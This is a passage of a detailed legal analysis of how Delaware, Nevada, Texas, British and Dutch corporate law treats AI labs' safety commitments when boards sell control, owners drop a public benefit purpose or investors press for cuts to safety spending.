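Frederick Alexander and colleagues proposed a narrower version in another 2014 article that Cook cited. They thought a court might look closely at whether the directors tried to get the greatest total value from a deal, but defer to them on how to divide that value between shareholders and the public. Suppose a bidder offers a PBC lab $60 a share and promises to keep testing its models, but would have paid $63 with the same promise if the board had asked. The board has lost shareholders $3 a share without any benefit to the public, and a judge could fairly criticise that. But the board would decide whether to take $63 with testing or $66 without it.

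This division of work is attractive because Court of Chancery judges have decades of practice at spotting a careless sale process but no obvious way to put a dollar value on a lower risk of catastrophe.

### How the safe harbour ended the case

The shareholders had to allege facts suggesting that the committee failed at least one of the conditions in 365(b). They had already conceded that its members were disinterested.

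That left the question of whether the committee was informed, a word the statute does not define. Cook considered a lenient test, under which the directors would fail only if they had been grossly negligent, and a stricter one, under which their efforts to inform themselves had to be reasonable. The shareholders admitted they had no facts to show gross negligence. Their complaint also fell short under the stricter test, because PBC directors have to inform themselves about all three interests and the complaint covered only the search for a better price. In a later brief, the shareholders argued that the committee had not balanced the interests at all. Cook answered that a brief can't add to a complaint, and that the shareholders had no evidence for the claim. They could have asked to inspect MPower's records before suing but had chosen not to.

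For the condition about sound judgment, he applied the test for corporate waste. Under that test, a company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave" for a deal to count as waste. MPower had received money it urgently needed, so the deal was not waste.

The claim against the two funds also failed, because 365(b) treats protected directors as having satisfied their duties, so there was no breach for the funds to assist. By contrast, the certificate clause protects only the directors, so the seller's bank in the Rural/Metro case still had to pay. A company that buys a PBC lab therefore faces less risk from this kind of lawsuit than the buyer of an ordinary lab, whether it intends to keep the lab's safety commitments or drop them.

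Cook wrote that a plaintiff must allege facts showing that the directors did not reasonably inform themselves "as to the three interests", and this wording could cause trouble later. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) reads it as requiring the plaintiff to allege a failure on all three. Morrison Foerster notes that a director might then have a defence after considering only one. On that reading, a lab's board could hire three banks to study the price, never ask what its safety tests were for, and still count as informed. That would make little sense under a law that requires directors to balance all three interests. The rule also goes further than the case required, since the MPower shareholders had raised only one of them. A court facing such a board would probably want to limit it.

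### How much weight the ruling can bear

Cook decided the case on the complaint alone, without internal documents or testimony. He found that the shareholders had failed to allege that MPower's committee did not balance the three interests. He did not decide whether the committee had in fact balanced them, or how well. A future plaintiff can get the board's minutes before filing a complaint. If a lab's minutes had forty pages on price and nothing on the safety commitment, its directors would be in a weaker position than MPower's.

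Several passages are also not binding. Cook wrote that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim under two other protections, the certificate clause and the 2025 statutory safe harbour for conflicted deals, but he did not need either. He raised 365(c) although the defendants had not relied on it, and left open whether its exception covers any director's conflict or only conflicts among the directors who made the decision.

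Lawyers disagree about whether the conclusion on Revlon is a holding. Wachtell Lipton (2026) and Gibson Dunn treat it as one. Morrison Foerster says the court did not rely on it and future courts are not bound by it. The dismissal does rest on 365(b), which would have protected the committee anyway. Still, the conclusion follows so directly from the wording of 365(a) that another judge would struggle to avoid it. How closely courts will review a PBC sale is much less certain.

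The Delaware Supreme Court has not yet considered the question. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), a detailed account from September, does not mention an appeal. No later ruling seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though an appeal could have gone unreported.

The decision also covers only directors. Gibson Dunn stresses that 365(b) does not settle claims against a controlling stockholder for breaching its own duties. Cook did not consider whether the two funds, with a quarter of the shares and most of the leverage, already had control when they made the deal. At a lab dominated by one shareholder or group, minority shareholders might sue that shareholder or group instead if the safe harbour protects the directors.

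Finally, MPower's committee did not have to choose between money and the mission. The loan kept the company in business, which presumably helped its students as well as its shareholders. No Delaware judge has yet ruled on a PBC board that gave up a large sum for its public benefit, or did the reverse.

### The two bids again, at a PBC

Suppose the lab is now a PBC whose certificate names the safe development of AI as its public benefit. It still has 100 million shares and two equally certain cash bids, $60 a share with a promise to keep testing and $66 a share without one. The directors have no ties to either bidder. They get a valuation from their bankers and ask outside experts which dangers the tests would catch. They decide the testing is worth more than the extra $600 million and take the $60 bid.

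A shareholder who sued would probably lose. The directors were disinterested and informed, and shareholders received $6 billion, so the sale was not waste. The shareholder could argue that the directors deliberately gave up money to help strangers. That might prove bad faith at an ordinary company, but at a PBC the directors were doing what section 365(a) requires.

Suppose instead that the same directors read the same reports and take the $66. They might think the tests add little to what regulators already require, or that $600 million for shareholders outweighs a small reduction in risk. The safe harbour protects this decision equally. The directors have to weigh the testing, but they don't have to give it any particular weight.

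| What the board does | Ordinary lab | PBC lab |
|---|---|---|
| Takes $60 to keep the testing | Breaches the Revlon duty | May do so |
| Takes $66 and lets the testing go | Must do so | May do so |
| Takes $60 without asking what the tests achieve | Breaches the Revlon duty | At risk, because the directors may not count as informed |
| Takes $60 from a bidder who has promised the directors jobs | Breaches the Revlon duty | Loses the safe harbour |
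| Takes $30 to keep the testing | Breaches the Revlon duty | Unclear |

The $30 case is unclear. If waste is the only limit, the directors are safe, because shareholders would still receive $3 billion. But a judge who applied PBC enhanced scrutiny might find that giving up more than half the price was outside the range of reasonableness. So the question Cook left open makes little difference if a board accepts a modest discount for safety, but it could decide the case if the discount is very large.

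Although the law treats the $60 and $66 decisions alike, the directors will feel more pressure to take the $66 bid. Shareholders who would lose $6 a share have a reason to sue, and they can vote against the merger. The people who would lose the protection of the tests if the board took the higher bid can't sue or vote.

Morrison Foerster explains that some lawyers call PBC status a "sweet pill", by analogy with the poison pill, because it permits or even requires directors to turn down a higher bidder who won't support the mission. PBC status does permit this, but the claim that it requires it is hard to reconcile with section 365(b), which would protect an informed and disinterested board that accepted the higher bid.

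PBC status should also help a board that does not want to sell at all. Besides using the defences open to an ordinary lab, its directors could argue that the bidder would release dangerous models, without having to show that this would ever cost shareholders money. However, the MPower case did not involve a hostile bid, and a court might still apply enhanced scrutiny to a PBC's poison pill.

### Losing control by borrowing

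MPower never put itself up for sale. It ran short of cash and signed away control of its board less than ten weeks after the funds' first offer. Morrison Foerster notes that the plaintiffs did not claim that MPower's governing documents required a shareholder vote, and Cook dismissed the case even though no vote had been held.

The same thing could happen to an AI lab that depends on outside money to pay for chips and data centres. Suppose a PBC lab has promised its lenders to keep $2 billion in cash, and delaying its next model for safety testing leaves it $500 million short. An existing lender offers the money in return for a majority of the board seats and the right to convert its debt into shares at a low price. The directors could reasonably conclude that the lab can't protect anyone if it goes bankrupt. If they were disinterested, looked for alternatives and considered all three interests,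 the safe harbour would probably cover them.

The lab would still be a PBC, with the same public benefit in its certificate, and the lender's new directors would have to balance the same interests. Under the Delaware law that Cook cited, a director does not have a conflict merely because an investor chose them. The new directors could review the testing policy, decide that the lab could no longer afford it, and claim the protection of 365(b) for that decision too. The lender could also block a merger or a new investor that might have restored the policy, if its vetoes were like those at MPower.

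## Can the owners drop a public benefit purpose by vote or by selling?

If the board agrees, holders of a majority of the votes in a Delaware PBC can delete its public benefit purpose from the certificate of incorporation, or sell the company to a buyer who will delete it. Section 365 requires directors to balance profit against the public benefit, but it puts no such duty on shareholders when they vote or sell. A board can therefore rely on the purpose to turn down a $66 bid only while the owners choose to keep it.

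### How a PBC becomes an ordinary company

The simplest way to drop the purpose is to amend the certificate. JD Supra's *Delaware Implements Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* outlines the usual procedure, in which the board approves the change and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting power then vote for it. Because the majority is of all outstanding votes, not voting has the same effect as voting no. Shareholders can't propose the amendment themselves, so a board that wants to keep the purpose can refuse to act, though shareholders can elect new directors.

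The company is still a PBC while its directors consider the amendment, so they presumably have to balance the three interests in that decision too. This is a weak safeguard, because the safe harbour that protects an informed, disinterested board when it takes the higher bid would probably also protect one that recommends dropping the purpose.

A merger can have the same effect. If a PBC lab merges into an ordinary company and its shareholders receive that company's shares, the lab's certificate and the public benefit purpose in it cease to exist. If the buyer pays cash, it may keep the lab as a PBC subsidiary, but it then holds every vote and can delete the purpose at any time.

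### What Delaware repealed in 2020

Delaware used to make it harder for owners to drop a public benefit purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), a PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding stock to delete or change its public benefit. It needed the same vote to merge if its shareholders would receive shares in an ordinary company whose certificate lacked an identical public benefit.

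Companies also needed a special vote to become PBCs, set at 90% in 2013 and lowered to two-thirds in 2015, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. In 2020 the state lowered the requirement to a simple majority, both for becoming a PBC and for ceasing to be one, according to Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). The change made the PBC form easier to adopt but also easier to leave, as Fisch and Solomon point out in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021).

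Since the repeal, a mission's supporters need a larger stake to protect it. Suppose a PBC lab has 100 million shares with one vote each, and founders who care about safety own 35 million. Before 2020, they could have blocked an amendment to delete the purpose. Now the holders of the other 65 million shares can outvote them, and the founders would need 50 million shares to be sure of stopping the amendment.

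However, the old rule would not have stopped a cash sale. It covered only mergers in which shareholders received shares or another ownership interest, so a bare majority could already approve a merger for cash. The buyer would then have owned all the stock and could have met the two-thirds requirement for deleting the purpose.

A company can still set a higher voting threshold in its own certificate. The shoe company Allbirds, a Delaware PBC whose stated benefit was environmental conservation, needed approval from two-thirds of its voting power to remove that purpose in 2026. It had agreed in March to sell its shoe business for $39 million (Fortune, 2026), and then planned to buy AI chips and lease them out. In its *Proxy Statement* (2026), Allbirds asked shareholders to delete the environmental purpose because the new business would focus on it less.

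In June shareholders cast 26.9 million votes for the amendment and about 28,000 against, according to Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026). The votes in favour represented about 85% of total voting power.

The two-thirds threshold gave the purpose limited protection because one class of Allbirds stock carried ten votes per share. That class made up 29% of the shares but about 80% of the votes, so its holders could have passed the amendment alone. Shareholders could have approved the sale of the shoe business and kept the environmental purpose, because the board put the sale and the amendment to separate votes and made neither conditional on the other.

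### Who can sue to enforce the purpose

While a PBC still has its purpose, section 367 of the Delaware Code limits who can sue directors for failing to balance the three interests. At a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At a company listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less, so the threshold is $2 million if the company is worth more than $100 million.

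For a lab worth $1 trillion, the difference is enormous:

| | Stake needed to sue | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Private lab worth $1 trillion | $20 billion | 2% |
| Listed lab worth $1 trillion | $2 million | 0.0002% |

Only a few very large investors could sue the private lab, and they would often be the ones pressing it to move faster. A wealthy individual or a small fund could sue the listed lab. Going public therefore made Anthropic's directors easier to sue over safety, and OpenAI's planned listing would do the same for its directors.

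Members of the public, users, employees and safety researchers can't sue under section 367 unless they also own enough stock, even if they discover that a lab has stopped running its safety tests. Twenty researchers who each own $100,000 of shares in a listed lab could together meet the threshold.

Before 2020, section 367 covered only derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf (Delaware Code, *Derivative suits*, 2019). It now covers any suit to enforce the balancing duty, so small shareholders can't avoid the threshold by suing in their own names.

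Shareholders with enough stock to sue would still find it hard to win. In *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a guide for practising lawyers, Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020) suggest that shareholders could allege that the directors had stopped pursuing one of the three interests, or had pursued it so weakly that they were consciously disregarding it. Shareholders could also allege that the board had made a trade-off no rational person would make. A lab's shareholders might have a case if the board closed the testing team without ever discussing the company's purpose, but probably not if the board heard from the team and then cut testing from six months to two.

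Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo write that plaintiffs suing to enforce the public benefit purpose would have to seek an injunction instead of damages, unless the directors have a conflict of interest. The plaintiffs would pay lawyers to win an order that mainly benefits other people. Even if they won, a majority of shareholders could respond by voting with the board to delete the purpose.

Outsiders may not know when a board has neglected the company's public benefit purpose. A PBC must report to shareholders on its progress at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report or use an outside standard unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

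A takeover makes enforcement even harder. If a buyer acquires all of a PBC lab and keeps it as a subsidiary, the lab's directors must still balance the three interests, but the buyer is now the only shareholder who can sue them. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo think the buyer's own shareholders could in theory sue on the subsidiary's behalf, in a double derivative suit, but that this may be largely impracticable.

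### What a controlling stockholder owes

A controlling stockholder who wants to end a lab's safety commitments usually doesn't need to persuade anyone else. In Bershad v. Curtiss-Wright (1987), the Delaware Supreme Court held that stockholders may vote their shares in their own interest, and that a majority holder need not sell just because a sale would profit the minority. So a founder with 60% of the votes can protect a lab's mission by refusing any bid, or can vote to abolish it.

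The limits on this freedom protect the company and its other shareholders, not the public. In a 2024 case about the retailer Sears Hometown, the Court of Chancery held that a controlling stockholder who votes to change how a company is run must not knowingly or with gross negligence harm the company or its minority shareholders. Minority shareholders might argue that dropping a safety purpose would drive away customers and invite ruinous lawsuits. They would need evidence that the founder knew this or was reckless about it, and danger to the public would not be enough by itself.

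Controlling stockholders can also sell their own shares, normally at a higher price than other shareholders could get. The Revlon duty does not apply to such a sale because it governs the board's decisions. In Harris v. Carter (1990), the Court of Chancery recognised a limit on such sales. Sellers must investigate if a sensible person would suspect that the buyer is dishonest, for example because the buyer may loot the company. A buyer who openly plans to release models with less testing is not looting the company, so minority shareholders who care about safety would struggle to use this rule.

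Courts review a deal more strictly when the controlling stockholder gets something that the others don't, such as a merger with another company that stockholder owns. Before 2025, such a deal could generally avoid the entire fairness test only with approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the minority stockholders' votes.

The 2025 amendments to section 144 made these deals harder to challenge. For most of them, approval by either the committee or the disinterested stockholders is now enough, if those who approve are properly informed. A deal in which the controlling stockholder buys out everyone else still needs both. If a deal doesn't meet these conditions, the controlling stockholder can still defend it as fair.

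The amendments also narrowed the definition of a controlling stockholder. A holder now needs a majority of the votes, the right to elect a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with enough managerial power to amount to majority control. The two funds that rescued MPower held only 25.5% of its common stock before the deal, so they would have had difficulty meeting this definition on their shares alone. The amendments ended controlling stockholders' liability for damages when they breach only the duty of care, so a plaintiff seeking money from them now has much less to gain by proving gross negligence of the kind discussed in Sears Hometown.

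Gibson Dunn notes that the MPower ruling left open how the amended section 144 applies when a public benefit corporation has a controlling stockholder. But the section would probably have little effect on a simple vote to delete a safety purpose, because if every share gains or loses equally, the controlling stockholder gets no special benefit and courts lack the main ground for closer review.

### How xAI lost its public benefit status

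Elon Musk's AI lab xAI went through most of these steps in three years, though not under Delaware PBC law. X.AI Corp. was formed on 9 March 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023) on Nevada's business portal, SilverFlume. It was a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, whose purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of the company's compliance and a public report on its impact.

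xAI gave up this status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites a CNBC report on state records. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time. xAI was not being sold, so no duty to get the best price could have forced the change. Benefit status would also have given its directors more freedom to put safety ahead of profit. This looks like a decision by the company's owners, and they made it without any public explanation at the time.

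In March 2025 xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in exchange for shares. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025) reported that the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. Musk controlled both companies. xAI had already given up its status as a benefit corporation, so its directors no longer had to weigh a public benefit when they approved the purchase.

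SpaceX then acquired xAI in February 2026. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) put SpaceX's value at $1 trillion and xAI's at $250 billion. xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. Money was a plausible motive, since Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars in debt, little revenue and growing trouble with regulators after its chatbot spread sexualised images.

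SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control". Under the reasoning in QVC, neither would have triggered the Revlon duty even in Delaware, because Musk had control before and after each one. Shareholders could have objected that Musk was on both sides of the deal and had set an unfair exchange rate. Tesla's shareholders also had a stake in the exchange rate, because Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI the month before (Fortune, 2026). But a claim about the rate would have sought more money rather than more safety testing.

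xAI did have a safety policy. It published a draft risk management framework in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, after the merger with X. The merger with SpaceX did not legally cancel this framework. How strictly the lab now applies it is hard to judge from outside. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* covered an investor group's complaint about staff departures at xAI, which Musk said in March 2026 was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

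Some outside legal duties also survived the mergers. SpaceX's first IPO filing listed California's and New York's frontier AI laws among the regulatory risks facing xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may weaken the framework, but must publish the new version and explain any material change within 30 days. Musk can't waive these requirements by vote, although the law lets xAI's management decide most of what the framework contains.

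## Does the answer change outside Delaware?

The Revlon duty to seek the best price in a sale of control is a Delaware rule that Nevada, Texas, Britain and the Netherlands have not clearly adopted. The board of an ordinary Nevada company can probably accept a lower bid to protect a safety commitment, and a Dutch board has even more freedom to turn a bidder away. In Britain, the shareholders of a listed company decide whether to accept a bid and the board is not allowed to stop them, but a buyer can make promises that a regulator will enforce.

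### Constituency statutes

Delaware has no constituency statute for ordinary companies, but more than thirty other American states do. These statutes let directors consider the interests of employees, customers, suppliers, creditors and local communities as well as shareholders. Pennsylvania passed the first in 1983, and many other states followed during that decade's wave of hostile takeovers.

The weaker statutes only confirm that directors may consider other groups, so a judge could still hold that shareholders come first in a sale. The stronger ones add that directors need not treat any group's interests as dominant, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to get shareholders the best price.

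Both kinds of statute generally give directors permission but don't impose a duty. A lab's board could rely on such a statute to take a lower bid and keep its safety tests, but nobody could use it to force the board to. Critics object that directors who mainly want to keep their jobs can claim to be protecting employees or the public.

### Nevada and Texas

Nevada has one of the stronger statutes, *NRS 78.138*. Directors may weigh any group's interests and may conclude that shareholders are best served if the company stays independent. They don't have to treat the effect on any one group as the dominant factor. The statute doesn't give these groups a right to sue.

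Nevada judges a change of control by the same standards as any other transaction, except when directors resist a takeover in a way that impedes shareholders' right to elect or remove them, according to Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026). The directors then need reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company, and their response must be reasonable in relation to that threat. This resembles Delaware's Unocal test for takeover defences but covers far fewer cases. It would apply if a Nevada lab's board postponed an election that a bidder was about to win, but not if the board simply chose the lower of two bids.

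The Nevada Supreme Court has not formally rejected Revlon. National Law Review's *Does Revlon Make Nevada Tense?* reports that the court wrote that Revlon "appears to be in tension with Nevada corporate law" but left the question open because the plaintiff had not made a Revlon claim. Nevada legislators had earlier considered a bill, SB 203, whose original version rejected both Unocal and Revlon by name, according to National Law Review. A shareholder could still ask a Nevada court to adopt the price duty, but the statute's wording makes success unlikely.

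The directors of an ordinary Nevada lab therefore have much of the freedom that PBC directors have in Delaware. In the earlier example, they could probably take $60 a share with a promise of testing over $66 without one. But unlike PBC directors, they don't have to consider the people their company affects. After xAI gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2024, its directors could still put public safety ahead of profit, but they no longer had to consider safety.

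Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, wrote the business judgment rule into its corporate code in 2025. The new section covers listed companies and any others that opt in, according to Gibson Dunn's *Dexit Heats Up Texas Reforms Its Corporate Law* (2025). As the Texas Lawbook explains, a shareholder who sues must overcome the rule's presumption and prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law.

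The Texas Supreme Court does not appear to have decided whether Revlon applies in Texas. Even if it does, the new section would largely protect careless directors, but those who knowingly gave up $6 a share for the public's benefit would be less secure, because a shareholder could call that intentional misconduct. The question hardly matters at SpaceX, because Musk controls the vote.

A Delaware lab can reincorporate in either state if its board and holders of a majority of its voting power agree. In Maffei v. Palkon (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to TripAdvisor's planned move to Nevada, even though the move might protect its directors and controlling stockholder from future lawsuits. But the court stressed that the company was not moving to escape an existing or threatened claim, so a court might apply stricter review if a lab tried to leave during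 a takeover fight.

### Britain lets the shareholders decide

Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors of a British company to promote its success for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders. Directors must consider the long term, employees, the community, the environment and the company's reputation, but only in pursuing that goal. A board could defend safety testing as good for the business, much as an ordinary Delaware board could.

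If a company has other purposes, the section also requires its directors to pursue them instead of, or alongside, the members' benefit. A lab could therefore write the safe development of AI into its articles of association, the British counterpart of a certificate of incorporation. Shareholders normally need 75% of the votes cast to change the articles, more than the bare majority Delaware requires for a PBC. But a buyer who acquires every share can change the articles at once.

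British courts have imposed a duty close to Revlon's at least once. In Heron International v. Lord Grade (1983), the Court of Appeal held that directors must get shareholders the best price if they have decided to sell and have the power to choose between rival bidders. However, directors of a listed company rarely have that power, because a bidder can always go straight to the shareholders, as Law360's *UK Takeover Code Changes* (2023) notes.

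Under the Takeover Code, the rulebook for British takeovers, directors need approval from shareholders or consent from the Takeover Panel, which administers the Code, before they do anything that might frustrate a bid. The current rule, in the Panel's *Restrictions on frustrating action and other matters* (2023), applies from a bidder's first approach to the board. Outside the ordinary course of business, it covers issuing shares, buying them back, selling major assets and signing important contracts, so Unocal's buyback would have needed a shareholder vote.

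The timing of a safety commitment therefore matters. Suppose a listed British lab receives a bid and then signs a contract with the government that bars it from releasing untested models. If the contract is material and unusual for the lab, the directors have probably broken the rule. The same contract would be much less likely to break the rule if the lab had signed it a year earlier, because the Panel normally lets a company carry out a contract it signed before the first approach.

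The directors may still advise shareholders to reject the bid, and they may look for a buyer with a better safety record. They can't favour that buyer by giving it more information, since a rival bidder can normally demand the same information. Shareholders choose between a $60 bid with testing and a $66 bid without it, and section 172 does not restrict their choice.

Many labs would fall outside these rules. Since February 2025, the Code has covered a company only if it is registered in the UK, Jersey, Guernsey or the Isle of Man and its shares trade in one of those places or did until recently, with transitional arrangements until February 2027 (Takeover Panel, *Panel Statement 2024/24*, 2024). It excludes British companies listed only overseas (Penningtons Manches Cooper, *Companies to which the Takeover Code applies*, 2025). It also excludes most private companies, and DeepMind was private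 when Google bought it. The Panel proposed further changes in 2026, but Baker McKenzie (2026) describes them as generally minor and technical.

### What SoftBank promised when it bought ARM

Under the UK's Takeover Code, a bidder can give a post-offer undertaking, a promise that binds it after the deal. The Takeover Panel introduced these undertakings in January 2015, after Kraft bought the chocolate maker Cadbury and closed a factory despite reported assurances about its future. In 2014, while trying to buy AstraZeneca, the drug company Pfizer described its commitments to Britain as legally binding, but its chief executive then admitted to members of parliament that it planned job cuts (Fortune, 2016).

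A bidder doesn't have to give an undertaking, but it must keep any it gives. The Takeover Panel's *Post-offer undertakings and intention statements* (2014) requires an undertaking to be specific, to have a fixed period or deadline, and to be something an outsider can check without relying on the bidder's judgement. The Panel can demand regular reports, make the bidder pay for an independent supervisor and ask a court to enforce the undertaking. A statement of intention is much weaker, because the bidder can later change its mind.

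In July 2016 Japan's SoftBank agreed to buy ARM, a chip designer based in Cambridge, for about £24 billion. SoftBank promised to double ARM's British workforce within five years, employ more people abroad, keep the same proportion of staff in technical jobs and leave the headquarters in Cambridge. Thornton (2016), a barrister who acted for ARM, writes in *First scheme of arrangement including post-offer undertakings sanctioned by the court* that SoftBank was the first bidder to give unconditional undertakings under the new rule.

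The accounting firm Grant Thornton supervised the promises. SoftBank had to double ARM's British workforce from 1,749 to 3,498. The first yearly report put the number at 2,173, but some of those employees had transferred from other parts of SoftBank's business, which the rules allowed, according to ITPro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out*. In October 2020, ARM still had to hire 490 people within a year, according to Design And Reuse's *Arm committed to hire 490 UK staff by September next year* (2020).

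SoftBank kept its jobs promise, and ARM met the target in 2021 with more than 3,500 British staff. The promise protected those jobs only until it expired, and in 2022 ARM cut about 700 British jobs, roughly 40% of those it had added, UKTN (2022) reported.

Thornton reports that the judge who approved the takeover pointed out another weakness. SoftBank only had to keep a place in Cambridge that it *designated* as ARM's headquarters, and did not have to hold board meetings there. The judge did not assess whether the promises were adequate, considering that a political matter.

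An AI lab's buyer could use the same procedure, but safety is harder to measure than headcount. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" would be too vague. The Panel might accept a promise that, for five years, the buyer would not release any model until a named outside evaluator had tested it for listed dangers. But the buyer could keep that promise and ignore the results unless the undertaking also specified which results would block a release. The tests might also become obsolete within the five years.

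The Panel acknowledged in 2014 that it can prevent a breach more easily than it can reverse one. If a lab published a dangerous model's weights, a court order could not retrieve every copy. Few bidders have volunteered for this kind of supervision. Financier Worldwide's *The emergence of post-offer undertakings under the Takeover Code* found undertakings in only three deals at the time it was written.

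### How AkzoNobel refused to negotiate

In 2017 the American paint company PPG made three uninvited proposals to buy its Dutch competitor AkzoNobel. The last valued AkzoNobel at €26.9 billion, a premium of 39.7% (Vos 2017, *Akzo Nobel*). AkzoNobel's management board, which runs the company, and its supervisory board, which oversees it, both refused to negotiate. They argued that PPG's price was too low, that it had made no serious commitments to employees and other stakeholders, and that competition regulators might block the deal.

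Shareholders with about 18% of the company, led by the hedge fund Elliott, went to court to force talks (Fortune, 2017). They wanted a shareholder meeting to vote on dismissing Antony Burgmans, the supervisory board's chair. On 29 May, the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist company court in Amsterdam, refused to order the meeting.

According to the court's annual report, Ondernemingskamer (2018), a company's response to a bid is part of its strategy, which the management board sets under the supervisory board's oversight. The boards must explain their decision to shareholders afterwards but don't have to consult them first. AkzoNobel could refuse to call the meeting because Elliott was really trying to change the strategy.

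Vos notes that the court went further, allowing a board that weighs all stakeholders' interests to reject a bid most shareholders support, even if staying independent will probably earn those shareholders less. Airgas's directors had to show that they reasonably thought the price was too low, but a Dutch lab's board could reject a bid even if it agreed that the price was excellent.

That freedom has limits. AkzoNobel's boards had met more than 15 times and taken outside advice. XBMA's *DUTCH UPDATE* explains that directors may have to negotiate, for instance if the company has given up its plan to stay independent. The case also concerned stakeholders with close ties to the business, such as employees, so a lab's board would be making a newer argument if it rejected a takeover offer in order to protect strangers from a dangerous model.

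PPG withdrew on 1 June, but Elliott tried again with another fund, York. Together they held just over the 10% that shareholders need under Dutch law to request a meeting. On 10 August another Amsterdam judge called their request premature, because AkzoNobel had scheduled a meeting for September to explain its decision. Vos points out in *The second episode in the AkzoNobel saga* (2017) that the company announced the meeting too late for shareholders to add the chairman's dismissal to the agenda. Within days of the ruling, Elliott agreed to suspend its lawsuits.

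Even a successful vote might not have given Elliott a friendlier board. A foundation run by members of AkzoNobel's supervisory board had held 48 special shares since 1926, which let it make binding nominations to both boards. Since 2021, Dutch law has also let the boards of listed companies facing a hostile bid delay attempts to replace directors for up to 250 days.

### Comparing the rules

For a listed lab without a controlling stockholder, the rules work roughly like this:

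| Where the lab is incorporated | Can directors refuse a higher bid to protect the mission? | What can shareholders do? | Who can enforce a buyer's promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware, ordinary company | Not once they are selling control | Vote down a merger or replace the board | Whoever has rights under the contract |
| Delaware PBC | Yes | Vote down a merger or replace the board | Whoever has rights under the contract |
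| Nevada, ordinary company | Probably | Vote down a merger or replace the board | Whoever has rights under the contract |
| Texas, ordinary company | Unsettled, though directors are hard to sue | Vote down a merger or replace the board | Whoever has rights under the contract |
| Britain, with shares traded there | They can advise against it but not block it | Accept the bid themselves | The Takeover Panel, if the buyer gives a post-offer undertaking |
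| Netherlands | Yes, after careful consideration | Try to replace the board, which can be slow | Whoever has rights under the contract |

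## Can investors force safety spending to be cut when no sale is under way?

Investors almost never have a legal way to make a lab cut its safety spending when nobody is trying to buy the lab. The directors of an ordinary company can spend heavily on safety as long as they give a plausible business reason, and the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) don't even need one. But a lab also depends on investors for money, on a supplier for computers, and on its own staff, and any of them can pressure the board without going to court.

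### Ford's dividends and craigslist's free listings

In 1916 the Ford Motor Company made a profit of about $60 million and held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, stopped the large special dividends the company had been paying. He planned to double the factory, build a smelter and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, even though the company could sell every car it made at the old price. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10%, sued to get a dividend and stop the expansion.

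In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), Henry Ford's testimony gave the Michigan Supreme Court the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and should share it with the public. The court responded that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and that directors may choose how to pursue that goal but may not replace it. It upheld an order to pay a large dividend but refused to stop the company's expansion, because "judges are not business experts". The planned projects would cost about $24 million, which would leave the company with almost $30 million.

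The sentence about profit became famous, though Rhee (2023) calls it a gratuitous remark, and a Michigan ruling does not bind Delaware's courts. The outcome matters more for an AI lab. Ford lost on idle cash but won on how to run the business. A court would therefore have more reason to interfere if a lab hoarded $50 billion because its founder thought investors had earned enough than if it spent the money on testing.

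Ford also had selfish reasons that he could not safely give in court. According to Roe's *Dodge v. Ford* (2021), he had raised wages to keep out unions and motivate his assembly-line workers, whose cooperation he needed to protect a very profitable monopoly. Saying so would have damaged the company's reputation with workers and car buyers.

Delaware's closest equivalent is eBay v. Newmark (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster ran craigslist, a classified advertising site that let most people post for free, and together they owned about 72% of it. eBay owned the rest. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted a poison pill that stopped eBay from selling its whole stake to one buyer. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

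The Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the poison pill. It held that directors of a for-profit company cannot use one to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization". Newmark and Buckmaster had not seriously tried to show that their culture would ever make shareholders richer.

The court applied enhanced scrutiny because a poison pill is a takeover defence, so the directors had to justify it. Under the same opinion, judges give ordinary business decisions much more deference and will not question a rational belief that a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders. The court also upheld a change to board elections that ended eBay's guaranteed seat, and it did not require craigslist to charge for more of its listings.

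### What a suit over safety spending would have to prove

Suppose a lab that is an ordinary Delaware corporation has $10 billion in annual revenue and spends $2 billion of it on safety, while a similar competitor spends $500 million. A shareholder sues the directors for wasting the extra $1.5 billion.

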